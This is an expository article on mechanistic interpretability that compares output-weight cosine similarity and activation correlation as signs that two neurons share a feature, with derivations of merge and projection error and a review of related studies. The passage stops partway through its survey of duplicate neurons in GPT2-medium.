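# Output-weight similarity and activation correlation as signs that two neurons share a feature

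## What neurons read and write, and how their similarity is measured

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour by examining its internal parts. The smallest part that researchers commonly study is the neuron, a unit that takes in many numbers and puts out one. GPT2-medium, a small language model with 410 million parameters, has 98,304 neurons. Some neurons seem to do the same job as others, and it is useful to know which. An engineer who wants a smaller model could merge or delete the duplicates. A researcher who switches off one neuron and sees no change wants to know whether that neuron was idle or another one supplied the same output.

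GPT2-medium contains about 4.8 billion pairs of neurons, too many to test one by one, so researchers usually start from one of two measures that take little compute. The output cosine compares the vectors that two neurons add to the network's running state. The activation correlation compares the inputs on which they are active. Researchers often treat a high value of either as evidence that the two neurons "share a feature", but the phrase has several meanings, and a pair can share a feature in one sense and not in another.

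### From input weights to output vector

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts, at each position, which token comes next. For each position it keeps a vector called the residual stream, which has 1,024 entries in GPT2-medium. Every layer adds to this vector. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Attention layers carry information from one position to another, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately. The neurons are in the MLP layers. GPT2-medium has 24 of these layers, each with 4,096 neurons.

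Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, give the standard equation for such a layer. With x for the residual stream after normalisation and c for a constant vector, it comes apart into a sum over neurons:

MLP(x) = Σⱼ g(vⱼ · x + bⱼ) wⱼ + c

Each neuron j contributes one term, in four steps.

1. The model takes the dot product of x with the neuron's input weights vⱼ. The result is large when x points in roughly the direction of vⱼ.
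2. It adds a fixed number, the bias bⱼ. A strongly negative bias keeps the neuron quiet on most inputs.
3. It passes the total through a nonlinear function g, which gives the activation aⱼ. GPT2 uses GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero.
4. It multiplies the neuron's output weight vector wⱼ by the activation and adds the product to the residual stream.

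*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) works through a toy example of these steps without a bias. A neuron with input weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 receives the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so its weighted sum is 0.666. The nonlinearity is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, so the activation is also 0.666. To finish the example, suppose the output weight vector were (2, 0, −1). The neuron would add about (1.33, 0, −0.67) to the running state.

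A neuron reads with its input weights and writes with its output weights. Its activation changes from token to token, but its output weight vector is fixed after training, so everything it writes lies along a single line. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix gives a rough estimate of the neuron's direct effect on the prediction. For instance, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that raises the scores of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which represent years. This estimate is less informative for early neurons, because later layers transform what those neurons write before it reaches the output.

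Llama, Gemma and many other recent models use gated neurons. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes these neurons as having a second input vector, whose dot product with x is passed through the nonlinearity and then multiplied by the first vector's dot product with x. The activation can therefore be strongly negative, so the neuron can subtract its output vector as well as add it. For this reason, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) treats each gated neuron as two units, one for each sign of the activation.

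### The two measures

For neurons i and j, the output cosine is

cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) = (wᵢ · wⱼ) / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖)

Cosine similarity runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (same direction). It can be calculated from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. It ignores length, so a neuron can have a cosine of 1 with another whose output vector is ten times as long. GPT2 normalises the residual stream before each layer reads it, which removes any component that is equal across all entries. Gurnee and colleagues first subtract that component from the output vectors, because it has no effect on the model but would distort the cosines.

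The activation correlation is the Pearson correlation of the two activations:

ρᵢⱼ = E[(aᵢ − μᵢ)(aⱼ − μⱼ)] / (sᵢ sⱼ)

Here E is the average over all tokens in a dataset, and μ and s are each neuron's mean activation and standard deviation. This measure requires running the model over a lot of text. Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens to compare neurons across copies of GPT2 that started training from different random weights. Storing every activation for two models would have taken 36 petabytes, so they kept running sums and calculated the correlations from them at the end. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) also uses this measure to match neurons across separately trained language and vision models. The measure works just as well for two neurons in the same network.

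Pearson correlation is the cosine of the two activation records after subtracting each record's mean, and this subtraction matters. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) found that adding 1 to every activation in an image model lowered the plain cosine's score in a test of such metrics from 0.90 to 0.04, while the correlation's score stayed at 0.89. Such a constant shift makes no difference to the network, because the biases of the next layer can absorb it.

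Some researchers instead count how often two neurons are active on the same input. Raw counts are higher for neurons that are active often, even if they are unrelated. Two unrelated neurons that are each active on 20% of inputs will both be active on about 4%, or 400,000 out of ten million prompts. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel et al., 2026) addresses a similar problem in counting how often two neurons both rank among the most influential for a prediction. It replaces the raw count with a score for how far that count exceeds what the neurons' separate frequencies would produce.

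The correlation between two neurons' activations also depends on the dataset used to measure it. Two neurons whose activations differ only on French legal text will look identical on an English corpus.

### What cosine would chance produce?

In high dimensions, almost all pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a paper on text search, calculates a standard deviation of 0.036 for 768 dimensions, with more than 99.7% of random pairs having a cosine within 0.108 of zero. GPT2-small also has a width of 768. For GPT2-medium, which has a width of 1,024, the standard deviation is 0.031.

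A researcher looking for duplicates, however, usually takes one neuron and searches the whole model for its nearest neighbour, and the highest of many cosines is much larger than a typical one. Among 98,304 random directions, the usual approximation, √(2 ln n / d), gives a nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.15, and a more exact calculation gives about 0.14. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives an extreme-value law that implies a cosine of about 0.19 for the closest of all 4.8 billion pairs.

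Random directions are too lenient a standard for judging similarity, because training shapes real weights and can crowd them into part of the available space. By that standard, a cosine of 0.3 in GPT2-medium is remarkable. But if the output vectors of some layer varied almost entirely within 100 of the 1,024 dimensions, the standard deviation of the cosine between unrelated neurons would rise to 0.1, and the nearest of 98,304 neighbours would have a cosine of around 0.4 without sharing any function. Gerstner and Schütze found weights that are far from random in Llama-3.2-3B, where a quarter of the neurons have an output vector whose cosine with one of their own input vectors is above 0.5 or below -0.5. This would essentially never happen by chance.

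The remedy is an empirical baseline built from the network itself. For correlations, Gurnee and colleagues mixed the activations of a whole layer with a random matrix, which approximates a rotation, and recorded each neuron's highest correlation with any of these mixtures. They counted only the excess over that baseline as evidence that individual neurons matched. The same method can be applied to output vectors, since random mixtures of a layer's output vectors stay within the directions the layer uses. A simpler option is to rank a pair's cosine similarity against those of all other pairs from the same two layers.

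### Features, and neurons that have several

In this literature, a "feature" is usually a property of the input, or of the coming output, that the network represents, such as the text being in French or the next word being a year. Asking whether two neurons share a feature makes sense only with a meaning like this one. *Position* (2025), a paper on using learned dictionaries to discover unknowns, instead calls any single dimension of a layer's output a feature and reserves "concept" for a qualitative characteristic of the input. Under that definition every neuron is a feature, so two neurons could not share one.

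Neurons often don't correspond one to one with features. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. This complicates any comparison of pairs, because two polysemantic neurons may share one feature and differ in all the others. Gurnee and colleagues raise the possibility that neurons that look like duplicates agree on common features but differ on rare ones.

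The leading explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting these directions be only nearly perpendicular. The geometry in the previous section shows why there is room for them. A space of 1,024 dimensions holds at most 1,024 exactly perpendicular directions, but it can hold 98,304 random ones with hardly any pair's cosine exceeding 0.2. Superposition remains a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons could also arise in other ways, for example from a modest number of features that happen to lie at an angle to the neurons.

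To recover such features, researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE rewrites a layer's activations as a small number of active units chosen from a large dictionary. Its encoder determines which units are active, and its decoder assigns each unit a vector and adds up the active ones to rebuild the original. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the usual training objective, which is to minimise

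‖x − dec(enc(x))‖² + λ ‖enc(x)‖₁

The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction and the right-hand term penalises activity, with λ setting the balance. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. It therefore approximates the layer's computation, whereas an SAE only represents existing activations in a different form.

Neurons are still useful to study alongside these dictionaries. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as coherent as those of a transcoder unit, and that neurons are less coherent only when the sample includes weaker activations. They also found many transcoder units whose encoder and decoder both closely match those of a single neuron. These units accounted for over half of all unit activations in late layers.

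SAE units, like neurons, have a reading end and a writing end, and the dispute over what similarity at one end can establish recurs for them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) asserts that the cosine between two decoder vectors "directly measures semantic redundancy". In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) write that a high decoder cosine indicates that two units write in similar directions, but does not test whether the units are active on the same tokens. This narrower view follows from the definition, whereas "redundancy" adds a claim about what the network could do without, which the angle between two vectors cannot establish.

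### Four things that "share a feature" can mean

Two neurons might have the same trigger, meaning they are active on the same inputs. Activation correlation can provide evidence about this, but only for the inputs in the dataset.

Two neurons might instead have the same effect, pushing the model's state in the same direction whenever they are active. Output cosine measures how similar those directions are. Even for a single unit, the trigger and the effect can differ in meaning. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a unit that is active on words about cats and promotes words such as "cute". Among 215 SAE units from Gemma-2-2B with reliable descriptions of both what activates them and what they promote, the two descriptions did not express the same concept in 70.7% of cases. One unit responded to tourism and promoted Malibu and Kauai. The exact percentage should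 be treated with some caution because a language model helped to sort the cases, and SAE units are not neurons. Still, a label for what activates a unit is a poor guide to what the unit does.

Two neurons that write the same vector may still change the model's answer in different ways, because later layers process that vector together with everything else in the residual stream. Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same SAE unit in many different contexts and found that it rarely had a consistent effect on the output scores. Since even one unit's effect can vary with context, we can't assume that two units with identical output vectors have the same effect.

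In a stricter sense, two neurons share a feature only if they activate on the same inputs and have the same effect. This is closest to what people mean when they call two neurons duplicates. Neither output-weight similarity nor activation correlation can establish it alone.

The last meaning is about replacement: the network can lose either neuron and carry on, because the other suffices. Here observation ends and intervention begins. Ablation means setting a unit's activation to zero, or to its average, and measuring what changes. Feucht and Bau cite an image classifier in which zeroing a single "snow" unit cut accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%. For language models the usual yardstick is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before the intervention, p, and after it, q:

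KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(token) ln [p(token) / q(token)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If the intact model gives two tokens 50% each and the altered model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51.

Neurons are redundant, in the sense that one can replace another, when removing any one of them does little harm but removing all of them does much more. Shilov and colleagues identified six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". In the six layers involved, they switched off all the other MLP neurons except four that are active almost everywhere. Removing any one of the six then left the average divergence from the intact model at 0.06 to 0.07, hardly more than with all six in place. Removing all six raised it to 4.56.

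### What the combinations suggest

The cases below show the combinations of the two measures. The neurons are invented, and "raises" means that the neuron makes a word more likely to be the next token.

| | High activation correlation | Low activation correlation |
|---|---|---|
| **Output cosine near 1** | Both are active after "New", and both raise "York". Suggested reading: redundant. | One is active after "New" and the other after "Duke of". Both raise "York". Suggested reading: complementary. |
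| **Output cosine near 0** | Both are active after "New". One raises "York", and the other adds a signal that a place name is under way. Suggested reading: active together with different effects. | One is active after "New" and raises "York". The other is active in French text and raises French words. Suggested reading: unrelated. |
| **Output cosine near −1** | Both are active after "New". One raises "York" and the other lowers it. Suggested reading: partly cancelling. | One is active after "New" and raises "York". The other is active just after a mention of York and lowers it. Suggested reading: opposed controls on one output. |

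Each reading is a hypothesis that ablation can test. If the two neurons in the top left cell are redundant, removing one should have little effect, and removing both should make "New York" much less likely. If removing both also has little effect, the pair may be useless, or a third neuron may supply the same output. For the complementary pair, removing the neuron that is active after "New" should make "York" less likely after "New" but not after "Duke of". If two neurons are active together but have different effects, removing each one should harm the model's predictions in a different way on the same inputs.

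Two neurons can share an effect even when their output weights have a low cosine. Gerstner and Schütze note that the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). If the direction for "York" were (1, 1), two neurons with these vectors as output weights would both raise it, although their cosine with each other is exactly zero. Gerstner and Schütze made the point about input weights, but the same geometry applies to output weights. They caution against treating similarity of weights as similarity of meaning.

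Gurnee and colleagues report two neurons in GPT2-medium with nearly opposite output vectors. Their cosine similarity is −0.886, about 28 standard deviations from what random directions would give. Forcing one neuron to high activations made the model's next-token prediction less certain, while forcing the other made it more certain. Because they set the activations by hand, Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it is less clear whether the model itself uses these neurons to regulate its confidence.

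Reversing the sign of a gated neuron's non-gate input weights reverses the sign of its activation. If its output vector is also reversed, the two changes cancel and the neuron behaves as before. Two neurons that differ only in these signs would have an output cosine of −1 and an activation correlation of −1, even though they add the same vector to the residual stream on every token. A search for large positive values on either measure would miss them.

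## What the mathematics of the two measures implies

On every token, two neurons i and j in the same MLP layer together add

y = aᵢwᵢ + aⱼwⱼ

to the residual stream. The activation correlation describes the two numbers in this sum, and the output cosine describes the two vectors. Each measure gets an exact meaning from asking how much an engineer would lose by forcing the numbers, or the vectors, to agree. Write r for the activation correlation and, from here on, c for the output cosine. The constant vector in the layer's equation will go by the name "output bias".

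### The cost of merging two neurons

Suppose the engineer wants to delete neuron j and have neuron i do its work. Neuron i can supply only a scaled copy of its own activation, and the output bias can supply a constant. Linear regression gives the best scale and constant:

âⱼ = μⱼ + β(aᵢ − μᵢ), where β = r sⱼ / sᵢ

This prediction misses aⱼ by an amount that averages zero and has variance sⱼ²(1 − r²). The missing amount would have multiplied wⱼ, so the average squared error in the residual stream is

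E‖(aⱼ − âⱼ)wⱼ‖² = sⱼ²(1 − r²)‖wⱼ‖²

The output cosine does not appear in the formula because of how the engineer merges the neurons. She changes neuron i's output vector to wᵢ + βwⱼ and adds (μⱼ − βμᵢ)wⱼ to the output bias. The new vector can point anywhere, so the old ones need not have been similar. The merge is lossless when r is exactly 1 or −1, even if the two neurons write in perpendicular directions. The sign of r doesn't matter because the formula contains only its square.

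Suppose neuron j's activation has variance 1 and its output vector has length 2, so its contribution has variance 4. With r = 0.9, the merge leaves an error of 4 × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.76, or 19% of that variance. The error is about 0.08 with r = 0.99 and 3 with r = 0.5.

So two neurons can be good candidates for merging without being duplicates. For example, two neurons might both be active after "New", with one making "York" more likely and the other signaling that a place name is in progress. Neither could replace the other unchanged, but a single neuron with a combined output vector could replace both.

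Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, use a rule of this kind to shrink small networks that approximate chemical processes inside larger optimisation problems. By default they require an activation correlation of at least 0.99, so by the formula above, deleting a neuron loses at most about 2% of its variance. They also require the two neurons to switch on and off together on nearly all samples, but they don't compare the neurons' outgoing weights at any step. They then add a scaled copy of the deleted neuron's outgoing weights to the remaining neuron's and correct the next layer's bias. They fit the scale without a constant, so it differs slightly from β.

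The derivation applies only when both neurons are in the same layer. If neuron j were three layers later, the layers in between would receive its contribution too early. The error is also an average over a dataset, so two neurons with a correlation of 0.99 may still behave quite differently on a rare kind of input. Finally, the formula gives the error in the residual stream, and later layers may amplify that error or be unaffected by it.

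### The cost of sharing one direction

Now leave both activations alone and force neuron j to write along wᵢ. The closest it can come to its old output is the projection of wⱼ onto wᵢ, which has length |c|‖wⱼ‖. By Pythagoras, the part that goes missing has squared length (1 − c²)‖wⱼ‖². If the output bias keeps the average contribution correct, the average squared error is

sⱼ²(1 − c²)‖wⱼ‖²

This time r does not appear. With the same numbers as before, c = 0.9 gives an error of 0.76.

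Only merging saves a neuron, although the two formulas have similar forms. After projection, the layer still has to compute two activations, even though it writes both along one line. For example, two neurons with identical output vectors might both raise "York", one after "New" and the other after "Duke of". Projection loses nothing here because c = 1. Deleting one neuron and rescaling the other would still lose nearly all of the deleted neuron's contribution, because their activations are almost uncorrelated.

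Could the engineer replace the pair with one new neuron, with freshly chosen input weights? It would have to compute

g(vᵢ · x + bᵢ) + g(vⱼ · x + bⱼ)

If g is ReLU, each term is flat on one side of a boundary in the input space and rises on the other. Unless the two boundaries coincide, the sum bends along both. A single neuron bends along only one, so it can't reproduce the pair exactly, whatever its input weights. Two neurons that share an output direction but activate on different inputs therefore compute different functions, however close c is to 1.

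### Deletion without repair

An ablation experiment usually does not adjust the surviving neuron to compensate. Setting aⱼ to its mean changes the residual stream by (aⱼ − μⱼ)wⱼ, which has an average squared size of sⱼ²‖wⱼ‖². In the running example this is 4, whatever the values of r and c. Even if neuron i is a perfect duplicate of neuron j, its activation does not increase within the same layer to make up for the loss.

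If removing one of two duplicate neurons does little harm, the explanation must lie later in the network. It may be the final conversion of scores into probabilities, because a token's probability barely changes with its score once the token is far ahead. Suppose "York" leads its only rival by 8 points, of which two duplicate neurons supply 3 each. Its probability is 99.97%. Removing one neuron cuts the lead to 5 and the probability to 99.3%, a KL divergence of about 0.005. Removing both cuts the lead to 2 and the probability to 88%, a divergence of about 0.125. The second removal increases the divergence by over twenty times as much as the first, although each removes the same vector.

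This kind of backup requires the two neurons to push the output in the same direction on the same input. The neurons for "New" and "Duke of" cannot back each other up, because only one of them is active at a time. Neurons that are active together but push the output in different directions cannot do so either. Redundancy under ablation therefore depends on both output-weight similarity and activation correlation. It also depends on how far the token already leads the alternatives, which neither measure captures.

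### A product that hides its factors

It is tempting to combine the two measures into one number, and the variance of the pair's joint contribution seems to offer a natural way:

E‖y − E[y]‖² = sᵢ²‖wᵢ‖² + sⱼ²‖wⱼ‖² + 2rc sᵢsⱼ‖wᵢ‖‖wⱼ‖

Each of the first two terms depends on only one neuron. The last, the cross-term, measures how much the two neurons' contributions reinforce each other (if positive) or cancel (if negative). It depends on r and c only through their product. The table gives some cases for two neurons with unit variance and output vectors of length 2.

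| r | c | Variance of the joint contribution | Error from merging | Error from projecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 8.72 | 0.76 | 3.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.72 | 3.96 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 8.72 | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 14.48 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| −0.9 | −0.9 | 14.48 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The top three pairs have the same joint variance and the same product r × c. Yet an engineer could merge the neurons in the top row with modest loss, while merging those in the second row would lose almost everything. One advantage of the product is that it is positive for gated neurons with opposite signs on both measures, which do reinforce each other.

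### Neurons that share only part of what they write

So far each output vector has counted as a single thing. A polysemantic neuron may write several features at once, and then a moderate cosine becomes hard to read. Let f, g and h be perpendicular directions of length 1, each standing for one feature, and let the two output vectors be

wᵢ = (f + g)/√2 and wⱼ = (f + h)/√2

Both vectors have length 1, and half of each one's squared length lies along f. Of the four products in wᵢ · wⱼ, only the f · f term is nonzero, so the cosine is 0.5.

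In GPT2-medium, a cosine similarity of 0.5 is 16 standard deviations above the average for random directions, so the two vectors clearly have something in common. But the projection formula gives a loss of 75%. Moving neuron j's output onto wᵢ would halve the amount of f it writes, remove h entirely, and add some g, which it didn't write before. The pair is therefore a poor candidate for sharing a direction, even though it fully shares a feature.

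If two neurons each write n perpendicular features in equal amounts and share k of them, the cosine between their output weights is k/n. Two neurons that share one feature out of five have a cosine of 0.2, not far above the roughly 0.14 between nearest neighbours among random directions. A cutoff of 0.9 would miss every pair that shares fewer than nine features out of ten.

Activation correlation also takes an intermediate value when two neurons share only some of the contexts that activate them. Suppose neuron i is active in contexts F and G, and neuron j in contexts F and H, where each context covers a separate 1% of tokens and every activation is 0 or 1. Their activation correlation is 0.49, about halfway between 0 and 1, although they share F completely and don't share G or H at all.

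Two neurons also have a cosine of 0.5 if each writes a single, different feature and the two features' directions are 60 degrees apart. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher needs to know the directions f, g and h. A sparse autoencoder can supply candidates, but the answer then depends on the dictionary it has learned.

### Effective interference

SAE researchers have met the same problem under the name of interference. When a dictionary has more units than the space has dimensions, some decoder vectors must overlap, and researchers often take the cosine between two decoder vectors as the measure of how much the units disturb each other. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that an overlap matters only to the extent that the units are active together. For decoder vectors dᵢ and dⱼ of length 1 and activations zᵢ and zⱼ, they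 define effective interference as

Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ · dⱼ) E[zᵢzⱼ]

and split it into three factors:

Iᵢⱼ = overlap × co-activation frequency × conditional magnitude

The effective interference between two units is the product of their overlap, co-activation frequency and conditional magnitude. The overlap is the cosine between their decoder vectors, the co-activation frequency is the share of inputs on which both units are active, and the conditional magnitude is the average product of their activations on those inputs. With an overlap of 0.5, two units have an effective interference of 0.12 if they are both active on 4% of inputs with an average product of 6, or on 0.1% of inputs with an average product of 240. Two units that are never active together have no effective interference, even if their decoder vectors are identical.

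The reconstruction's average squared length (its "energy") equals the units' separate contributions plus twice the effective interference summed over all pairs. Costa and Tolooshams call effective interference constructive when it is positive and destructive when it is negative. It closely resembles the cross-term above, but it uses the average product of the activations, without subtracting the means, instead of their covariance. Two independent units have a correlation of zero, but any overlap between their output weights still contributes to effective interference on inputs where both are active.

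The definition applies to any representation that is a sum of vectors multiplied by their activations, including that of an MLP layer. Costa and Tolooshams develop the theory for activations that are never negative, which fits ReLU neurons. Gated neurons would need the signed version, which Costa and Tolooshams outline but leave for later work. They also show that the plain cosine would be enough only if the average product of activations were the same for every pair.

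An SAE's encoder computes how active each unit should be from the combined vector. When two co-active units overlap heavily, part of one unit's contribution leaks into the reading for the other. Costa and Tolooshams derive four ways training can deal with this leakage, depending on what the architecture allows.

1. *Turning the vectors apart.* If the encoder must use the same unit-length vectors as the decoder, with no bias, training pushes co-active units towards perpendicular directions. Units that never meet feel no such direct push.
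2. *Subtracting the average.* A learned bias can remove the average leakage into a unit, though not the leakage on each particular input.
3. *Turning down the gain.* The encoder can scale its response. A unit with an average activation of 4 and an average leakage of 1 needs a gain of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.
4. *Separating reading from writing.* With an "untied" encoder, which has its own directions, a unit can ignore what its neighbour writes while their decoder vectors still overlap.

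To test this, they trained four families of SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each dictionary had 16,384 units, of which about 40 were active on a typical token. An average pair of units is therefore active together on roughly six tokens in a million, so most overlaps almost never have an effect. In the constrained SAEs, total squared overlap between decoder vectors rose during training, while squared effective interference fell from its peak. A researcher who tracked only cosines would have concluded that interference was increasing.

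With untied encoders, constructive and destructive interactions together amounted to about 40 to 50% of the reconstruction's energy. Much of this cancelled out, leaving a net contribution of about 15 to 25%. The cancellation was more complete in the tied versions, so the net figure could be near zero even when interactions of both signs were large. Publicly released SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, trained with a different method, showed the same general pattern.

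MLP neurons have separate input and output weights, as SAE units do. In SAEs, this separation let co-active units keep overlapping decoders, so MLP neurons that are active together plausibly often write in partly similar directions. This is only an analogy, because an SAE is trained to reconstruct a vector, while an MLP layer is trained to help predict text.

Effective interference describes how a reconstruction divides its energy among units. Costa and Tolooshams state that it does not imply anything about causal relevance or downstream behaviour. "Constructive" refers only to the sign of a term. For judging neuron pairs, the three factors are more useful separately than as a product, for the same reason that r and c are more useful than r × c.

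### Similar vectors for different features

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a high output cosine shows that two units represent the same thing. It describes autoencoders trained on passages of Wikipedia text, each reduced to a list of which of 10,000 common words it contains. The network must compress this list into a much smaller vector and then recover it. Each word is a separate feature by construction, so the number of features is known.

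The network gives each word i a vector uᵢ and reconstructs that word's entry as

x̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖uᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σ (uᵢ · uⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

where xⱼ is 1 if word j is present and 0 if it is absent, and the sum runs over all the other words. In the usual account of superposition the sum is noise, which the network keeps small by making the vectors nearly perpendicular and filters out with a negative bias. But if two words tend to occur together, the presence of one is evidence for the other, and an overlap between their vectors can help. Prieto and colleagues found that "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas" in this way.

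The effect can be large for words about the Beatles. On its own, the entry for "Beatles" was almost unrecoverable, but given the rest of the passage, the network explained more than half of the entry's variance. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained the word. When similar contexts occurred without the word, the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false positive.

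Such overlaps also allow smaller weights. Filtering out interference takes a vector of length about 1 for each word, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of words. In a solution that uses the correlations in the data, they add up to only about the number of dimensions in the compressed vector. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours the solution with the smaller total. In line with this, Prieto and colleagues found that clusters of related words were distinct at 200 dimensions and weaker at 800, and that adding weight decay at 800 brought them back.

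The features "December" and "Christmas" have similar vectors because they often occur together. A researcher who found this pair in a trained model, without a list of the true features, might easily mistake one for a near-duplicate of the other. The experiment also shows that r and c are not independent, since a correlation in the data can produce an overlap in the weights. The direction of this effect depends on the network. The tied, unit-length SAEs pushed co-active vectors apart, while weight decay in this experiment's autoencoders drew them together.

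A shared direction also does not always come from co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained another small network to give the position of one American city relative to another, showing it each pair of cities at most once so that no two cities were correlated in the data. The network still arranged the cities as a map, and linear readouts recovered the coordinates of cities that had not been used to fit them. The geometry here reflects quantities that the task requires. These are toy models of features, and Prieto and colleagues say that their setting does not capture the full richness of language models.

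### Does a model's behaviour fix the cosine at all?

Two networks can behave identically and yet differ in their cosines. Nielsen and Grivas (2026), in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, a paper at a workshop of the ICML conference, prove this for the vectors in a language model's unembedding matrix, which has one vector uₖ for each token k. If h is the final state of the residual stream, the softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

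p(k) = exp(uₖ · h) / Σₘ exp(uₘ · h)

Adding the same vector t to every token's unembedding vector adds t · h to each score. This multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by exp(t · h), which cancels. All probabilities therefore stay the same for every input, but the angles between the unembedding vectors change.

For any two different tokens, we can choose t to make the cosine either −1 or 1. Setting t = −(u₁ + u₂)/2 gives −1 because it places the two vectors on opposite sides of the origin. Setting t = u₁ − 2u₂ gives 1 because it turns them into 2(u₁ − u₂) and u₁ − u₂, which point the same way. For example, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8. The first choice turns them into (0.1, −0.3) and (−0.1, 0.3), and the second into (0.4, −1.2) and (0.2, −0.6).

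Subtracting the average unembedding vector first removes the freedom to shift, but labels with a low cosine can still both have high probability on the same inputs, as Nielsen (2026) points out in an earlier single-author version, *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*. For example, three tokens could have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), which already average zero. If h is (5, 5), their scores are 5, 5 and −10, so the first two tokens get almost exactly 50% each despite a cosine of 0. Fixing the lengths of the vectors gives no guarantee either.

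The usefulness of a cosine between two output vectors depends on the operation that uses them. A softmax ranks "York" above "Jersey" exactly when (u_York − u_Jersey) · h is positive, so only the difference between the two vectors matters. Nielsen and Grivas show that the cosines between all such differences determine which rankings a model can produce. For a sigmoid classifier, which decides on each label separately, the cosines between the vectors themselves are enough to determine which combinations of labels are possible.

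The proof does not carry over directly to neurons. Adding t to every output vector in an MLP layer would change the layer's output by t times the sum of all the activations. That sum varies from token to token, and in general nothing downstream cancels the resulting change. The nearest equivalent is the uniform component that Gurnee and colleagues subtracted from GPT2's output vectors.

Cain (2026) observes that one can apply any invertible linear map to a network's hidden representation and undo it in the weights that read that representation, without changing the network's function. Such a map can greatly change the cosine between two neurons' output vectors. If it stretches the second coordinate tenfold, output vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) become (1, 0) and (0.8, 6), and their cosine c falls from 0.8 to 0.13. The share of neuron j's contribution lost by projection, 1 − c², then rises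 from 36% to 98%. The activations don't change, so their correlation r and the share that a merge would lose, 1 − r², stay the same.

In most transformers, normalisation removes much of this freedom. Each layer divides its input from the residual stream by a measure of that input's size, and uneven stretching would change the size by different factors for different inputs. Rotations preserve both the size and cosines, so the output cosine in a transformer is less arbitrary than the cosine between unembedding vectors. However, it gives every direction in the residual stream equal weight, while later layers respond more strongly to some directions than to others. Two output vectors with a cosine of 0.99 can have very different effects if their small difference lies along a direction to which the next layer responds strongly.

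## Surveys of near-duplicate neurons in trained models

The algebra above shows what a high r or c means, but not how often trained networks contain pairs with high values. Most of the evidence comes from surveys that compare separately trained networks. If a neuron reappears in several of them, its behaviour probably reflects something in the data rather than an accident of one training run.

### Matching units across image networks

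Matching units by correlation goes back to Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random starting weights, and the four were almost equally accurate (58.65% to 58.84%). To find out whether the networks had also learned the same internal features, Li and colleagues ran them on the same images and correlated each unit with every unit in the same layer of another network. They then paired the units in two ways, either matching each unit with its most correlated partner, even if several units shared that partner, or choosing the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation.

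In the 96-unit first layer, the correlation between a unit and its best partner in the other network ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3, so some units had almost exact counterparts and others had no close match. When requiring one-to-one pairs changed a unit's partner, the new partner was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to cover human faces where another uses five. One-to-one pairing then leaves the sixth unit with a nearly unrelated partner, because its good match is already paired with another unit.

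Pearson correlation measures only linear relationships. Repeating the matching with mutual information, which also captures nonlinear ones, left seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer unchanged. This is decent evidence that the strongest matches don't depend on the choice of statistic. But mutual information also compares only activations, so the check doesn't show whether the matched units have the same effect on later layers.

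### The GPT2 survey

Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to five copies of GPT2-medium, using one as the reference. For each of the reference copy's 98,304 neurons, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four copies, over 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. A neuron's excess correlation is the amount by which its highest correlation exceeds the random-mixture baseline, averaged over the four copies.

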